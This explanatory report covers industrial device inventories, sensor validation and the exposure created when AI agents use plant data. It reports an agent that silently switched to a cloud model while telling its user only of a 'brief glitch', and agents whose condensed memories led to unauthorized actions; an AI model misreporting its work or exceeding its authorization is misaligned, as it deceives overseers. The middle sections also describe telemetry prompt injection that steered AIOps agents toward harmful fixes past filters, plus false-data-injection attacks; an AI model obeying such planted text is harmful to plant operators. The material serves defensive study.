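The test equipment of Niedermaier and colleagues, two racks with the same 12 industrial devices in each, shows how a listening tool can infer a device's probable model from a single message. Suppose the tank's PLC is the Siemens controller in the second rack, and the tool has a record only of the matching controller in the first.

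The tool first receives a broadcast, a message that switches forward to every device on the local network. Devices regularly send broadcasts to find the hardware address that belongs to a network address, so a tool on any unused port can receive them. This one comes from a PLC with hardware address 28:63:36:C6:CC:67, so the tool has now detected the PLC.

Manufacturers buy hardware addresses in blocks, and a public register shows who owns each block. The first half of this address, 28:63:36, belongs to Siemens. That doesn't prove Siemens made the device, because the address may identify only the maker of the network card, as CISA notes. The block's owner also doesn't show whether the device is a controller or an operator panel.

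The second half narrows the choice, because manufacturers often assign consecutive addresses to one product. The nearest device on record is a Siemens CPU 1211C controller at 28:63:36:C6:C7:D4. The addresses are written in hexadecimal, or base 16, and the gap between them is:

C6CC67 − C6C7D4 = 493 in hexadecimal = 1,171

A block of this size holds about 16.8 million addresses, so the two identical Siemens controllers are close together. But the distance between addresses can be a misleading sign of whether two devices are the same model. In the same racks, two different Wago controllers, a 750-889 and a 750-880, are only 1,020 addresses apart, closer than the Siemens pair. Two identical Moxa network devices are almost 2.9 million apart because they were made at different times.

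A sensible tool would therefore attach a confidence to its guess. The percentages that follow are invented to show the method. Suppose that 80 percent of earlier matches at this distance proved correct, which gives odds of 4 to 1 that the device is a CPU 1211C. The tool then notices that the device answers other machines on port 102, the port for Siemens's own protocol. If 90 percent of CPU 1211Cs do this, and 30 percent of the devices that the tool would otherwise mistake for one, the clue is three times as likely if the guess is right:

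4 to 1 × (90 ÷ 30) = 12 to 1, or about 92 percent

The inventory entry becomes "Siemens CPU 1211C, 92 percent". A native query for the model and serial number could raise that confidence to near certainty. That identifies the PLC, but nothing in the traffic links it to a tank. To classify it, someone has to match the address to a drawing, a project file or a cabinet on the factory floor.

The calculation also assumes that no one is impersonating the device. An intruder can give a laptop the PLC's hardware address, and a copied password or certificate might also get the laptop past an access check. *Physical-Layer Fingerprint-Space Capacity Analysis for 100BASE-TX Devices in IIoT* (2026) explores one defense for wired industrial networks that recognizes each device by tiny electrical variations in the signals it transmits. These variations depend on the physical hardware, so they are harder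 to copy than an address.

### Why a wired sensor stays invisible

LT-101 has no network address and sends only an analog current, so a listening tool cannot capture traffic from it, a switch stores no entry for it, and a ping sweep cannot reach it. A discovery tool can query the PLC and may find the value 62 in a memory location, but an unlabeled value could equally be a temperature, a setpoint or the result of a calculation. If someone disconnected the sensor and programmed the PLC to supply a constant 62, the network traffic could look the same.

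The table compares what each method can find out about LT-101 with what it can find out about two other devices.

| Method | PLC | Wireless vibration sensor | Wired level sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Address, protocol, sometimes model | Usually only its gateway | Nothing |
| Native query | Model, serial number | Perhaps a list held by its gateway | At most a value in the PLC |
| Switch and address tables | Address and port | Its gateway's address and port | Nothing |
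| Project file | Hardware and program | Often nothing | Name, terminal and intended range |
| Walking the plant | Nameplate, location | Nameplate, location | Nameplate, location, actual wiring |

Maintenance software can't query a plain transmitter for its model and range, but it may be able to query a newer one that also sends digital messages, if the PLC's input module can pass them on.

NIST says that automated network-mapping tools capture only devices that use the Internet Protocol, and it advises documenting the rest by hand. CISA likewise calls for a physical inspection as well as a network survey. For the tank, a technician would find the sensor, read its nameplate and follow its wires to the terminal. The inspection is slow, but it would also reveal the spare with the wrong range.

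### How accurate identification is

Researchers report high accuracy in some tests, but they have measured different things. Niedermaier and colleagues detected all 24 of their devices and identified more than 66 percent, which they say is better than existing tools. Every device announced itself at least about once a minute, partly because monitoring software in the test network polled each one for its status every second. Full detection would take longer in a plant with devices that wake once a day.

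At the high end, *Early-Stage IoT Device Identification Using Passive Network Traffic Analysis* (2026) reports up to 99 percent accuracy on a data set of 37 devices. The internet of things (IoT) covers connected equipment from cameras to industrial sensors. The method uses only the first few seconds of traffic after a device joins the network and does not read the content of its messages. It suits a plant that wants to stop an unknown device at once, but is less helpful with a controller that joined the network ten years ago and has not restarted since.

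Real networks also lose, delay and reorder messages. *Robust Lightweight IoT Device Fingerprinting Under Network Traffic Anomalies* (2026) explains that these disturbances alter the traffic patterns used to identify devices, which makes identification less reliable. Devices that nobody has recorded before are also hard to identify, and in a plant they are often the ones that matter. According to *Physical-Layer Fingerprint-Space Capacity Analysis*, studies that identify wired devices by their signals have mostly used fixed sets of devices. A program trained on 37 devices may classify a new one as the most similar of the 37 unless it is designed to return "unknown".

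At 99 percent accuracy, the best result, a plant with 2,000 networked devices would still have 20 wrong labels. At 66 percent, it would have about 680 devices with a wrong label or none. These studies test whether a program can recognize a device or its model, but not whether it can tell which tank a controller fills. An agent needs that information before it uses the controller's data.

### How incomplete inventories are

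Survey data on this subject is indirect. SANS surveyed 330 professionals on how well their organizations could detect threats at each Purdue level (Christopher, 2025, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*). Twenty percent reported full coverage at level 3 (where the historian sits), 10 percent at level 2, and only 6 percent at levels 0 and 1, where controllers and sensors produce an agent's data. Thirty-one percent had either no formal central inventory of their active remote access points or no inventory at all.

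None of these percentages measures how many devices are missing from an inventory, and a plant can list a PLC correctly without monitoring it for attacks. Spending also suggests that companies see a gap. Half of the respondents had added or significantly expanded tools for inventory or network visibility in the previous year, more than for any other technology in the survey, and 54 percent planned to invest in them over the next one to two years. These figures may already be out of date, since SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) announced a webcast on a newer edition for November 10, 2026.

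The survey is not wholly independent of Dragos, which sells discovery tools designed specifically for OT. Christopher once worked for Dragos, which is Lee's company, and Lee contributed a comment to the publication. Dragos also uses the results in its marketing, where its *SANS State of OT Security 2025* presents them as a reason to buy OT-specific discovery tools.

CISA's guide describes what a complete inventory would contain and gives high priority to 14 fields, including a device's manufacturer, model, network address, physical location, role and criticality (how much harm its failure or compromise would do). A plant that filled them in would have identified its devices and largely classified them. The field for the department that owns the device has only medium priority. The guide, which is voluntary, also tells plants to update the inventory whenever a device arrives or leaves, even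 during an emergency repair.

CISA wrote its list for security teams, and the list omits some information that an agent's developers need. It has no dedicated field for a sensor's measuring range, unit or last calibration. CISA gives low priority to the source of a device's clock, although an agent can't judge how old a reading is without a reliable time. A plant could complete every field for the tank's PLC and still not know that the sensor connected to it has the wrong range. A plant that supplies data to agents should probably add the missing sensor details, as well as the label for each sensor's readings in the historian.

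### Lee's argument that visibility must come before AI

Lee's article of September 11, 2026 argues that industrial companies should establish monitoring of their OT before they adopt much more AI. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Companies are moving AI into the control loop, under pressure that leaves less time for testing.
2. Attackers are already inside industrial networks that nobody monitors for them. A group that Dragos calls KAMACITE spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure, and another, ELECTRUM, attacked renewable energy systems in Poland in December 2025.
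3. After an attack, malfunction or mistake, investigators need data recorded in the OT environment to find the cause, and too many organizations have not collected it.
4. AI adds automated decisions to these environments and makes causes harder to trace.
5. Monitoring works. Organizations with comprehensive OT visibility detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry.
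6. Companies should therefore install monitoring designed for OT now, before AI makes their systems more complex.

The points about finding causes are the most convincing, and they do not depend on statistics. When the planning agent approved a batch based on a 50-minute-old reading, an investigator would have needed to know that the gateway had lost its connection, that the script had dropped the reading's status, and what the tool had returned to the agent. Without those records, the shortfall might look like a leak or a faulty pump. Network monitoring would supply only some of them. It could show that the PLC had stopped answering at 9:10, but records of the agent's queries and decisions would have to come from its own log.

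The evidence about attackers comes mainly from Dragos, which investigates such groups and sells protection against them. This commercial interest does not make the evidence false, and NIST's list of incidents includes the Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and 2016 that Lee attributes to ELECTRUM, although NIST does not name the group.

The comparison of five days with 42 is weaker than it looks, and Lee has a commercial interest in it. Companies that pay for comprehensive monitoring probably also have more staff, better backups and well-rehearsed plans, any of which could shorten an incident. Christopher's survey suggests these advantages go together. Organizations that considered themselves fully prepared for future threats were almost four times as likely as others to have full visibility of an attack's stages. They were also more likely to include field technicians in exercises and to have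 stronger controls on remote access. To isolate the effect of monitoring, a study would have to compare companies similar in these other respects.

Lee's 42-day average may also differ from the length of a typical incident, because a few very long incidents can raise an average. If nine companies contain an attack in two days and a tenth takes 402, the average is 42 days. Lee's figure could therefore be consistent with Christopher's finding that nearly half of incidents were detected within 24 hours and 60 percent contained within 48. The two sources also cover different events, since Christopher's SANS figures include incidents of every kind and Lee's only ransomware. In one respect, Lee's comparison may understate the difference, because an industry-wide average presumably includes the well-monitored companies.

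The figures are also weak evidence about agents. Ransomware usually becomes obvious when it locks files, and it often produces unusual traffic as it spreads. An outdated tank level travels to the cloud in the same kind of message as a correct one, so a tool that looks for intruders has nothing unusual to detect.

Lee's advice on timing is sound if it means a plant should know the source of a reading before an agent acts on it, but harder to defend if every device must be visible before any agent may start. To let an agent read the tank's level, a plant has to check the sensor, PLC, gateway, script and store. That may take days, while a full inventory of a large site could take months. The smaller check is reasonable for an agent that only reads exported data. A full inventory is much easier to justify if the agent can send commands to the control system, because an attacker could use an overlooked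 device elsewhere on the network to reach the same controls.

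## What an unclassified sensor exposes once an agent uses its data

A plant that starts using an agent before finishing its inventory will probably feed it some readings from unclassified sensors. Suppose a contractor strapped a wireless temperature sensor to a pipe near the tank for a trial and left it behind. Its gateway still sends readings to the historian under the label TX-17, but nobody now at the plant knows why the sensor is there. An agent searching the historian for patterns finds that TX-17 tends to rise a few hours before the inlet pump slows down, and starts to rely on it when recommending maintenance.

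### Exposure, vulnerability and risk

Exposure here means what an unauthorized person could learn, change or reach because of a connection. A vulnerability is a weakness that such a person could exploit, such as a default password on TX-17's gateway. Risk combines the chance that somebody will exploit a vulnerability with the harm that would follow. A gateway with a default password has little exposure if it sits in a locked cabinet with no outside connection, while a fully updated gateway that accepts connections from anyone on the internet is exposed even if it has no known flaw.

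Security guidance usually applies the word to network routes. One of the eight principles in NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies, is to limit the exposure of a plant's connections. Alston & Bird's *Secure Connectivity for Operational Technology*, a law firm's summary, describes the target as communication routes that outsiders can reach or that nobody controls. That is too narrow for a plant with an agent. If software acts on readings, a false reading can affect the plant even when no outsider can open a connection to it. Three kinds of exposure therefore matter:

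- **Disclosure:** pooled readings reveal how a process runs.
- **Influence:** anyone who can alter a reading, or the text that accompanies it, can steer the agent without touching the agent.
- **Reach:** the link that carries readings out may also let commands in.

### Disclosure

A stranger can learn almost nothing from a single reading of 62 percent, but much more from a year of readings. If the tank's volume falls by 25 cubic meters three times every weekday, the stranger can infer that the plant makes three batches and uses 75 cubic meters a day. Temperatures could show the heating steps of the recipe, and motor currents could show which machines run at night.

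CISA warns that measurements such as voltage, pressure and flow can reveal an organization's activities. A model trained on them may retain traces of information that would otherwise soon disappear. Attackers can also use a central store of OT data to plan a more precise effect on the physical process. For example, they could learn from the tank's history how fast it fills and how long operators usually take to respond to an alarm.

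Where the agent runs affects how much data leaves the site. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a home-automation system with lights, switches, motion sensors and a camera. In a ten-minute session of 280 operations, messages between the local agents and devices sent no data outside the private network. Ten comparable operations through a cloud service sent about 65 kilobytes to outside addresses. However, the local result covers only traffic captured on one computer, and the paper describes the system's AI models as running at cloud providers.

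They also showed that running an agent on a local model can fail to keep data on site, without notice. When they sent one agent 109 kilobytes of sensor data, more than its local model could handle, the software switched to a cloud model. The agent reported only a "brief glitch", and the device messages did not change. A factory that hosts its agent on site to protect trade secrets could leak them this way unless it blocks such a switch or monitors outgoing traffic.

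CISA advises companies not to share sensitive data with AI models that outside parties host. Staff can apply that rule to the tank's level because they know what it measures, but TX-17 might be on a hot-water pipe or on the one reaction step that competitors would pay to learn about, and it has no owner to ask. No one has ranked its importance either, so its data will probably go to the cloud with everything else. The plant could withhold the data until someone traces the pipe, but the agent would then lose its early warning about the pump.

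### Influence

Someone who controls one of an agent's inputs can influence its decisions. A person who warms TX-17, or changes its value in the gateway, could lead the agent to recommend stopping a healthy pump. They could also influence the agent through text, because gateways and connected sensors often have fields for a device name, description or maintenance note, and an agent may read these along with the value.

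Text is dangerous because a language model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions that someone has planted in the data. Planting them is called prompt injection. But the text need not contain an instruction. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define a condition called judgment integrity, under which irrelevant additions must not change an agent's decision:

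J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the data the agent has to read, and J is the agent's decision. The symbol δ stands for added content that would not change the correct answer, and ⊕ means adding that content to the data. If someone writes "the most reliable sensor on site" in TX-17's description, the agent's advice about the pump should stay the same.

Qu and colleagues analyzed 11 defenses for agents and concluded that none meets all four conditions they consider necessary, one of which is judgment integrity. For example, a defense called CaMeL derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so planted text cannot change that sequence, but the text can still bias how the agent assesses what it reads.

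Even this condition does not cover forged readings. If someone changes the tank's reported level from 37 to 62 percent, the data support approving the batch, and an agent with perfect judgment would still approve it.

### Experiments with manipulated telemetry

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether agents that run computer infrastructure can be influenced. Such an agent does for a website roughly what a maintenance agent does for a pump. When an alert arrives, the agent reads the system's telemetry (event logs, performance measurements and records of requests), works out a cause, and recommends or applies a fix.

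The attacker in these tests could use only the public side of a website and did not know how the system worked inside. But websites often record part of what a visitor sends, especially when a request fails, and the agent later reads those records. The attacker used this to insert a false explanation for the errors and a harmful suggested fix into the telemetry.

They tried every combination of the following:

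- three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel reservation site
- two designs of agent, called ReAct and Flash
- two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1
- three harmful fixes: installing software from a malicious source, going back to a version with a known flaw, and weakening a security setting

That makes 36 combinations, and five runs of each gave 180 trials. A trial counted as a success for the attacker if the agent's answer matched the harmful fix. Another AI model made that comparison, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 trials they checked by hand.

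The attack succeeded in about 90 percent of trials. (*Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, a summary by Koetzle and Pasquini for a security conference's website, gives 89.2 percent.) The rate was 96 percent with GPT-4o and 84 percent with GPT-4.1, the more capable model. It also depended on how much text an outsider could get into the telemetry. The rate was 97 percent on the social network but 82 percent on the hotel site, because there the attacker could control only the web address of each request, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the text.

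The agents usually accepted malicious text when it looked like a diagnosis, although a genuine log would have no reason to contain advice on repairs. Pasquini and colleagues repeated the test with ten standard prompt injections, which openly try to override an agent's instructions, in the setting where their own attack had worked best. None succeeded, and in more than half of the runs the agent recognized the text as malicious. According to Koetzle and Pasquini, the text disguised as a diagnosis also got past prompt injection filters from Microsoft and Meta every time, and past a research method called DataSentinel 85 percent of the time.

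The agents also made the false diagnoses more convincing. In one trial, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to its explanation. A reviewer reading the recommendation would have seen a correct fact next to an invented cause. This suggests that human approval, a common safeguard for agents, is weaker when the reviewer sees only the agent's summary.

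The researchers then built a two-stage defense, AIOpsShield. Before the agent goes into service, the defense sends a harmless marker through every public entry point and searches the telemetry for it to find the fields that an outsider can write to. While the agent is running, AIOpsShield replaces the content of those fields with neutral names such as "User#12". The same content always gets the same name, so the agent can still notice that one visitor caused a hundred errors.

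None of the original attacks succeeded when repeated with this defense in place, and the agents did their normal work almost as well as before. The test did not include new attacks designed to get around the defense. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the defense could miss telemetry without a regular structure, or a field that nobody found during setup. It also does not stop an attacker who can tamper with the agent's tools.

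### What carries over to factories

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) distinguish between evidence from direct tests of these agents and principles borrowed from other fields. The telemetry experiments tested agents that manage websites, so they are only borrowed evidence for factories, and some parts transfer better than others.

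The attacker's easy access does not carry over to TX-17, because anyone can send a request to a public website, but altering TX-17 would normally require being near it or getting into its gateway or network. A plain wired sensor such as LT-101 is even harder to use for this attack because its analog current cannot carry a sentence. The harmful fixes were also changes to software, which an agent that can only recommend maintenance cannot make. Both models are now well out of date. GPT-4.1 resisted somewhat better than GPT-4o, so newer models may do better still, although 84 percent is far from safe.

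The agents' tendency to treat telemetry as evidence probably transfers to factories, since a maintenance agent also has to treat it that way. Factories also have plenty of text that someone could alter, including alarm messages, device descriptions and repair notes. An agent looking for the cause of a slow pump might treat a false note about a faulty valve much as the agents in the experiments treated a false note about a web server.

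The defense Pasquini and colleagues used applies only partly to a plant. They could remove what visitors wrote because their agent did not need it to find a fault. A plant could similarly replace free text from devices with neutral names, and would lose little if its agent needed only the values. But it cannot mask the values themselves, because a pump agent needs the temperature, so a forged temperature passes through the defense unchanged.

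AIOpsShield also depends on knowing in advance every kind of record the system can produce. An unclassified sensor does not meet that requirement. Nobody has listed TX-17's text fields or established who can edit them, so a filter built from the plant's documentation would leave them out.

Missing classification also makes a forged number harder to spot. The tank's level should rise when the inlet valve opens and fall when a batch starts, so a reading of 62 percent in the middle of a large batch looks odd. Nobody knows how TX-17 should behave, so a jump from 48 to 71 degrees could be an attack, a failing sensor or a normal cleaning cycle. The agent can compare the jump with the sensor's past readings, but those show only what is usual, and if an attacker has been changing the values for months, they will include forged values too.

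A reading can also affect an agent's later tasks, because some agents store their conclusions in memory and consult them again. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which software merged and condensed such memories. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, a claim survived but the limits on how far to trust its source disappeared. An agent might therefore start with "TX-17, an unidentified sensor, suggests that the pump is overheating" and end up with "the pump overheats". In the same tests, this loss led to unauthorized actions, and storing a label for the source's authority with each memory eliminated them. A plant could label memories based on TX-17 as "unclassified" even before it finds out what the sensor measures.

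### Reach

CISA warns that adding AI to OT can create new attack paths reachable from the internet. The link to the agent could well be one of them. If a cloud service collects readings by connecting to a gateway in the plant, the plant's firewall needs an opening for incoming connections, and others may try to use it too.

The protocol can matter as much as the firewall, because MQTT can carry commands in the same way as readings. When Zhan and colleagues tested the central MQTT server in their home system with a malicious program that was already connected, the server accepted a command with no sender, one with a false sender, a repeated copy of an old command, and a message published directly to a safety-critical topic. A typical command took effect and was confirmed in about 117 milliseconds, too fast for a person to intervene.

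These results come from a home system without signed messages or restrictions on who may publish to which topic. A plant can add both, but someone has to write the restrictions. An engineer could write a rule that lets LT-101's gateway publish only the tank's level, but no one can write an equally precise rule for TX-17's gateway without knowing what depends on it. Blocking that gateway might stop something important, so it is tempting to leave its access broad. If it shares a login with other equipment, it may then be able to send a command to the inlet valve.

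The lack of a ranking also delays repairs. When a manufacturer announces a flaw in a gateway, the security team starts with the devices that matter most. TX-17's gateway is unranked, so its repair waits, even if the gateway could reach the valve. The team may have little time. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models in a 2026 test by the consulting firm Booz Allen reached an industrial control network from its compromised perimeter in just over 16 minutes.

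### Sending data out without letting commands in

With push-based transfer, which CISA and its partners encouraged in their December 2025 guidance, the plant starts the connection itself. For the tank, it could work as follows:

1. A computer inside the plant opens a connection to a server outside the OT network.
2. It sends the latest readings, with their times and status codes.
3. The firewall refuses every connection that starts from outside.
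4. The agent queries the copy on the outside server and never contacts the historian or PLC.

Rockwell Automation's *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology*, a summary of the NCSC principles, similarly recommends forcing all traffic to be "outbound-only". The phrase usually describes which side starts a connection, but most network connections carry data both ways once they are open. An MQTT program in the plant can connect outward to publish the tank's level and then receive commands over the same connection. To prevent this, the plant has to configure the program to only publish, and set the server's permissions so that the program can't subscribe to anything.

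One-way hardware does not depend on those settings. A typical design has only a light transmitter on the plant's side of an optical fiber and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can travel back. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* argues that this protects even obsolete equipment that nobody can update. Waterfall sells such hardware, but the physical argument is sound for that link.

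The one-way link also blocks useful traffic from coming back. The outside server cannot request a lost message again, so the sender may have to transmit everything more than once. Remote repairs and software updates need another route. Waterfall also sells a switch that opens such a route for a limited time, but outside systems can reach the internal network again while it is open.

| Link to the agent | Can outsiders start a connection? | Can commands return over the link? | Does a false reading get out? |
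|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service connects to the plant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plant pushes data over a two-way connection | No | Yes, unless settings prevent it | Yes |
| Plant pushes data through one-way hardware | No | No | Yes |

The last column is the same in every row because all three links are built to deliver readings. If someone forges the tank's level in the gateway, one-way hardware carries the false figure to the cloud unchanged, and the planning agent approves a batch that the tank cannot supply. A planner reads the approval on an office computer and tells the operators to start the batch, so no command has to return through the link. Disclosure also remains a risk because the plant is still sending out its readings.

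A one-way link also blocks inbound traffic only on its own path. If the contractor who installed TX-17 fitted its gateway with a cellular modem, the gateway has its own internet connection, and that traffic bypasses the plant's firewall and one-way hardware. The plant would have to find that modem before it could say it accepts no outside connections.

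## What makes a sensor reading valid

A tank level reading can be false because somebody forged it or because the sensor is faulty, and a secure link to the cloud delivers it either way. Plant operators who want an agent to rely on a reading of "62 percent" therefore have to judge the reading itself. The word "good", which engineers often use to describe readings, covers five properties, and a reading can have some of them without the others.

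### Five properties of a reading

A reading is authentic if it comes from the device named on its label and nobody has altered it on the way. It is timely if it was measured recently enough for the decision at hand, and plausible if the process could produce that value. It is consistent if it agrees with other evidence, such as a second sensor or the flow into the tank. It is true if it is within a stated tolerance of the physical quantity, such as 2 percentage points for the tank's level.

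Each of the first four can hold while the reading is false:

| Property | A reading that has the property and is still false |
|---|---|
| Authentic | The signal does come from the sensor at LT-101, but that sensor is a spare with the wrong range, so the PLC calculates 50 percent when the tank is at 62 |
| Timely | The sensor took the measurement a second ago, but a blockage in its connecting pipe has trapped an old pressure |
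| Plausible | The sensor sticks at 62 percent while the level climbs to 80, and both values are normal for this tank |
| Consistent | Two sensors agree on 56 percent because a technician set both up for a denser liquid than the one in the tank |

The two sensors in the last row can be genuine, up to date, within range and in agreement, and still give the wrong level. They measure pressure, so the conversion to a height depends on the liquid's density. If the liquid is 10 percent less dense than the setting assumes, 3.1 meters of it reads as 2.79 meters, or 56 percent instead of 62. A third sensor with the same setting would give the same wrong reading.

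A reading can also be true without being authentic. If an operator measures the tank with a dipstick and types 62 into the system under the label LT-101, the number is right, but LT-101 did not produce it. A system that accepted only authenticated readings would reject the operator's more accurate figure.

Software cannot directly check whether a reading is true, because it has access to the physical process only through instruments. A validated reading is therefore one that has passed stated checks of source, time, plausibility and agreement with other evidence, and it can still be wrong. Listing the checks, as in "passed range and time checks, no second sensor", lets an agent's developers judge how far to rely on the reading, which they cannot do from the word "valid" alone.

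### Common faults and the checks that catch them

A bias is a constant error, such as a sensor that reads 5 points high at every level. Drift is an error that grows slowly as parts age. A stuck value stays the same while the process changes, and a dropout is a period with no new readings. Wrong scaling means the conversion from signal to units uses the wrong range, and a wrong label attaches a correct value to the wrong place. Wrong scaling and wrong labels can occur even when the sensor works properly, since both usually come from setup mistakes.

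*A Methodology for Online Sensor Recalibration*, a study of nuclear plant instruments by Ramuhalli, Muhlheim and colleagues, cites analyses that found more than 35 failure mechanisms in transmitters, most of which change the calibration or response time. Over 90 percent of the sensors in such plants stay within specification for about 18 months, but a plant with 2,400 sensors, the top of the study's range, could still have up to 240 out of specification. Manual checks cost an estimated $3,000 to $6,000 per sensor over that period, so few factories are likely to check as thoroughly as a nuclear operator. Some sensors age faster than others. *Garbage In, Breach Out* (2026), an unsigned SecureWorld trade article, describes gas detectors that lose sensitivity and respond more slowly while still giving believable numbers.

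The simplest test is a range check, which rejects any value outside set limits. If a wire breaks, the current falls to zero, the PLC's formula gives −25 percent, and the check rejects the reading. The check misses any error that leaves the level between 0 and 100 percent.

A rate-of-change check rejects readings that change faster than the process can. If the inlet can deliver at most 30 cubic meters an hour to the 50-cubic-meter tank, the level cannot rise by more than 1 percentage point a minute, so a jump from 62 to 75 in one second must be an error. A drift of half a point a month is too slow to trigger this check. Engineers can also set a minimum rate of change, because a working sensor's signal normally fluctuates a little and a sensor with a perfectly flat signal may be stuck. The minimum check has to run before the data reaches a historian that stores only changes above a threshold,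 because dropping the small fluctuations makes every steady tank look like it has a stuck sensor.

A time stamp check catches dropouts, provided that the original time and the status code have survived the trip to the cloud.

Duplicate sensors can reveal errors that look normal in isolation. If two sensors give different readings, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't identify which. With three, a controller can vote by taking the middle value, so readings of 62, 61 and 48 give 61. Voting fails when the sensors' errors have the same cause, as with the wrong density setting. Ramuhalli and colleagues report that the US nuclear regulator has accepted continuous comparison of duplicate pressure, level and flow transmitters in place of routine manual calibration. The regulator still requires a calibration "backstop" in case a whole group drifts together.

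A physical balance compares a reading with what must follow from other measurements. If a pump moves 10 cubic meters into the tank, the level should rise by 20 points. With the spare sensor, set for 6.2 meters instead of 5, it appears to rise by only 16.1:

20 × (5 ÷ 6.2) = 16.1

The same test does not detect a constant bias. A level sensor that reads 5 points high before the transfer also reads 5 points high afterward, so the measured rise is still 20 points. Finding that error requires an absolute reference, such as a second sensor or a dipstick.

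| Fault | Example on the tank | What is most likely to catch it | What it usually passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Reads 5 points high at every level | Duplicate sensors | Range, rate, time stamp, balance of level changes |
| Drift | Error grows by half a point a month | Duplicate sensors, unless all drift together | Range, rate, time stamp |
| Stuck value | Stays at 62 while the tank fills | Balance, or a minimum rate of change | Range, time stamp |
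| Dropout | Nothing new since 9:10 | Time stamp | Range, if the system repeats the last value |
| Wrong scaling | Shows 50 at a true level of 62 | Balance, duplicate sensors | Range, rate, time stamp |
| Wrong label | Another tank's level appears as LT-101 | Balance | Range, rate, time stamp |

Plants can buy software that runs many of these tests. GE Digital's product page *Sensor Health* lists tests for range limits, missing data, constant values, bias, drift and rate of change. But a plant must know a sensor's expected range to run a range check, and where the sensor sits in the process to use it in a balance. For an unclassified sensor such as TX-17, the stray temperature sensor near the tank, a plant can do little more than check the time stamp and compare each value with earlier ones.

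### Residuals and a worked flow balance

Engineers generalize the balance with a short piece of algebra. The readings z depend on the true quantities x:

z = Hx + e

H is a table of numbers (a matrix) that describes how each reading should follow from the true quantities, and e holds the measurement errors. Software finds x̂, the estimate that fits all the readings most closely, usually by making the sum of the squared differences as small as possible. What remains is the residual, the gap between each reading and the value it should have had:

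r = z − Hx̂

Suppose a pipe carrying 100 cubic meters an hour splits into two branches that carry 60 and 40. Each of the three pipes has a meter. Only two quantities are independent, because the inflow must equal the sum of the two branches, so x consists of the branch flows and H is:

| Meter | Depends on branch 1 | Depends on branch 2 | True flow | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
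| Branch 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Branch 2 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 35 |

The last meter reads 5 too low, so the readings do not balance:

100 − 60 − 35 = 5

Each meter normally has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The three meters' errors are independent, so the imbalance has a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73. An imbalance of 5 is therefore 5 ÷ 1.73 = 2.9 standard deviations. If all the meters were working properly and their errors followed a bell curve, an imbalance at least that large would occur about once in 260 checks, so the software flags a fault.

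It cannot say which meter is to blame. The best-fitting flows are 98.33 at the inlet and 61.67 and 36.67 in the branches, which spreads the discrepancy evenly:

r = (1.67, −1.67, −1.67)

All three residuals are the same size, so the inlet meter could be reading 5 cubic meters an hour too high, or either branch meter 5 too low. All three meters could also be correct, because a leak of the same size would produce identical readings. If a second meter on branch 2 read 40, it would balance with the inlet and branch 1, and only the comparisons that include the original branch 2 meter would fail, which would show that the original meter is at fault.

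The threshold has to balance missed faults against false alarms. Many engineers would set it at 3 standard deviations to limit false alarms, but that would miss this fault. With a threshold of 2.9, software checking every minute would raise five or six false alarms a day. If the random errors are independent from one reading to the next, averaging ten readings reduces the standard deviation of the imbalance to 0.55, and a persistent gap of 5 becomes more than 9 standard deviations. However, the software can't flag the fault until it has ten readings.

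Real processes have more sensors and messier equations, so researchers often replace H with a model trained on past data. Ramuhalli and colleagues trained a neural network on a laboratory flow loop to predict one pressure sensor's readings from the sensors around it, and treated a residual of more than 1 percent of the sensor's span as drift. They report more than 95 percent accuracy in prediction and drift correction. They also note that, as with the three meters, drift in one sensor disturbs the residuals of several when a model uses every sensor to predict every other. Their method avoids this partly by assuming that the process has changed whenever several sensors seem to drift at once. That assumption would be wrong if a technician had miscalibrated all of them on the same day.

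Their system then corrects the faulty sensor, using the model's prediction in place of an independent pressure gauge. This can adjust the calibration only near the current operating point. A downstream user, such as an agent, then receives a reading that is partly the model's estimate. The plant should probably label it that way, because checking the reading against the same model would not independently confirm it. Plants have been slow to adopt even the simpler task of detecting drift. When Ramuhalli and colleagues wrote in 2022, Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, seemed to be the only plant routinely using such monitoring to extend calibration intervals.

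### Errors that leave no residual

Now suppose the inlet meter and the meter on branch 1 each read 5 too high, while the true flows stay at 100, 60 and 40:

105 − 65 − 40 = 0

The balance is perfect, and two of the three readings are wrong. No threshold helps, because there is nothing to measure against it.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result. Grid operators estimate the state of a network from many meters and discard readings with large residuals. If an attacker adds errors a to the readings, and those errors have the form a = Hc for some set of numbers c, the best-fitting estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

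(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This equals the original residual. The false readings describe a different but physically possible state of the system, so every equation still holds. In the pipe example, c = (5, 0) represents a false increase of 5 in the flow through branch 1, and multiplying it by H gives errors of 5, 5 and 0.

Liu, Ning and Reiter also showed that, with m meters and n independent quantities, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always build a hidden error. For the pipes, that is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 meters. Each extra meter raises the number by one, which is a good argument for redundancy. The attacker also has to know H. An outsider may not know it, but stolen configuration files or a year of exported readings would help.

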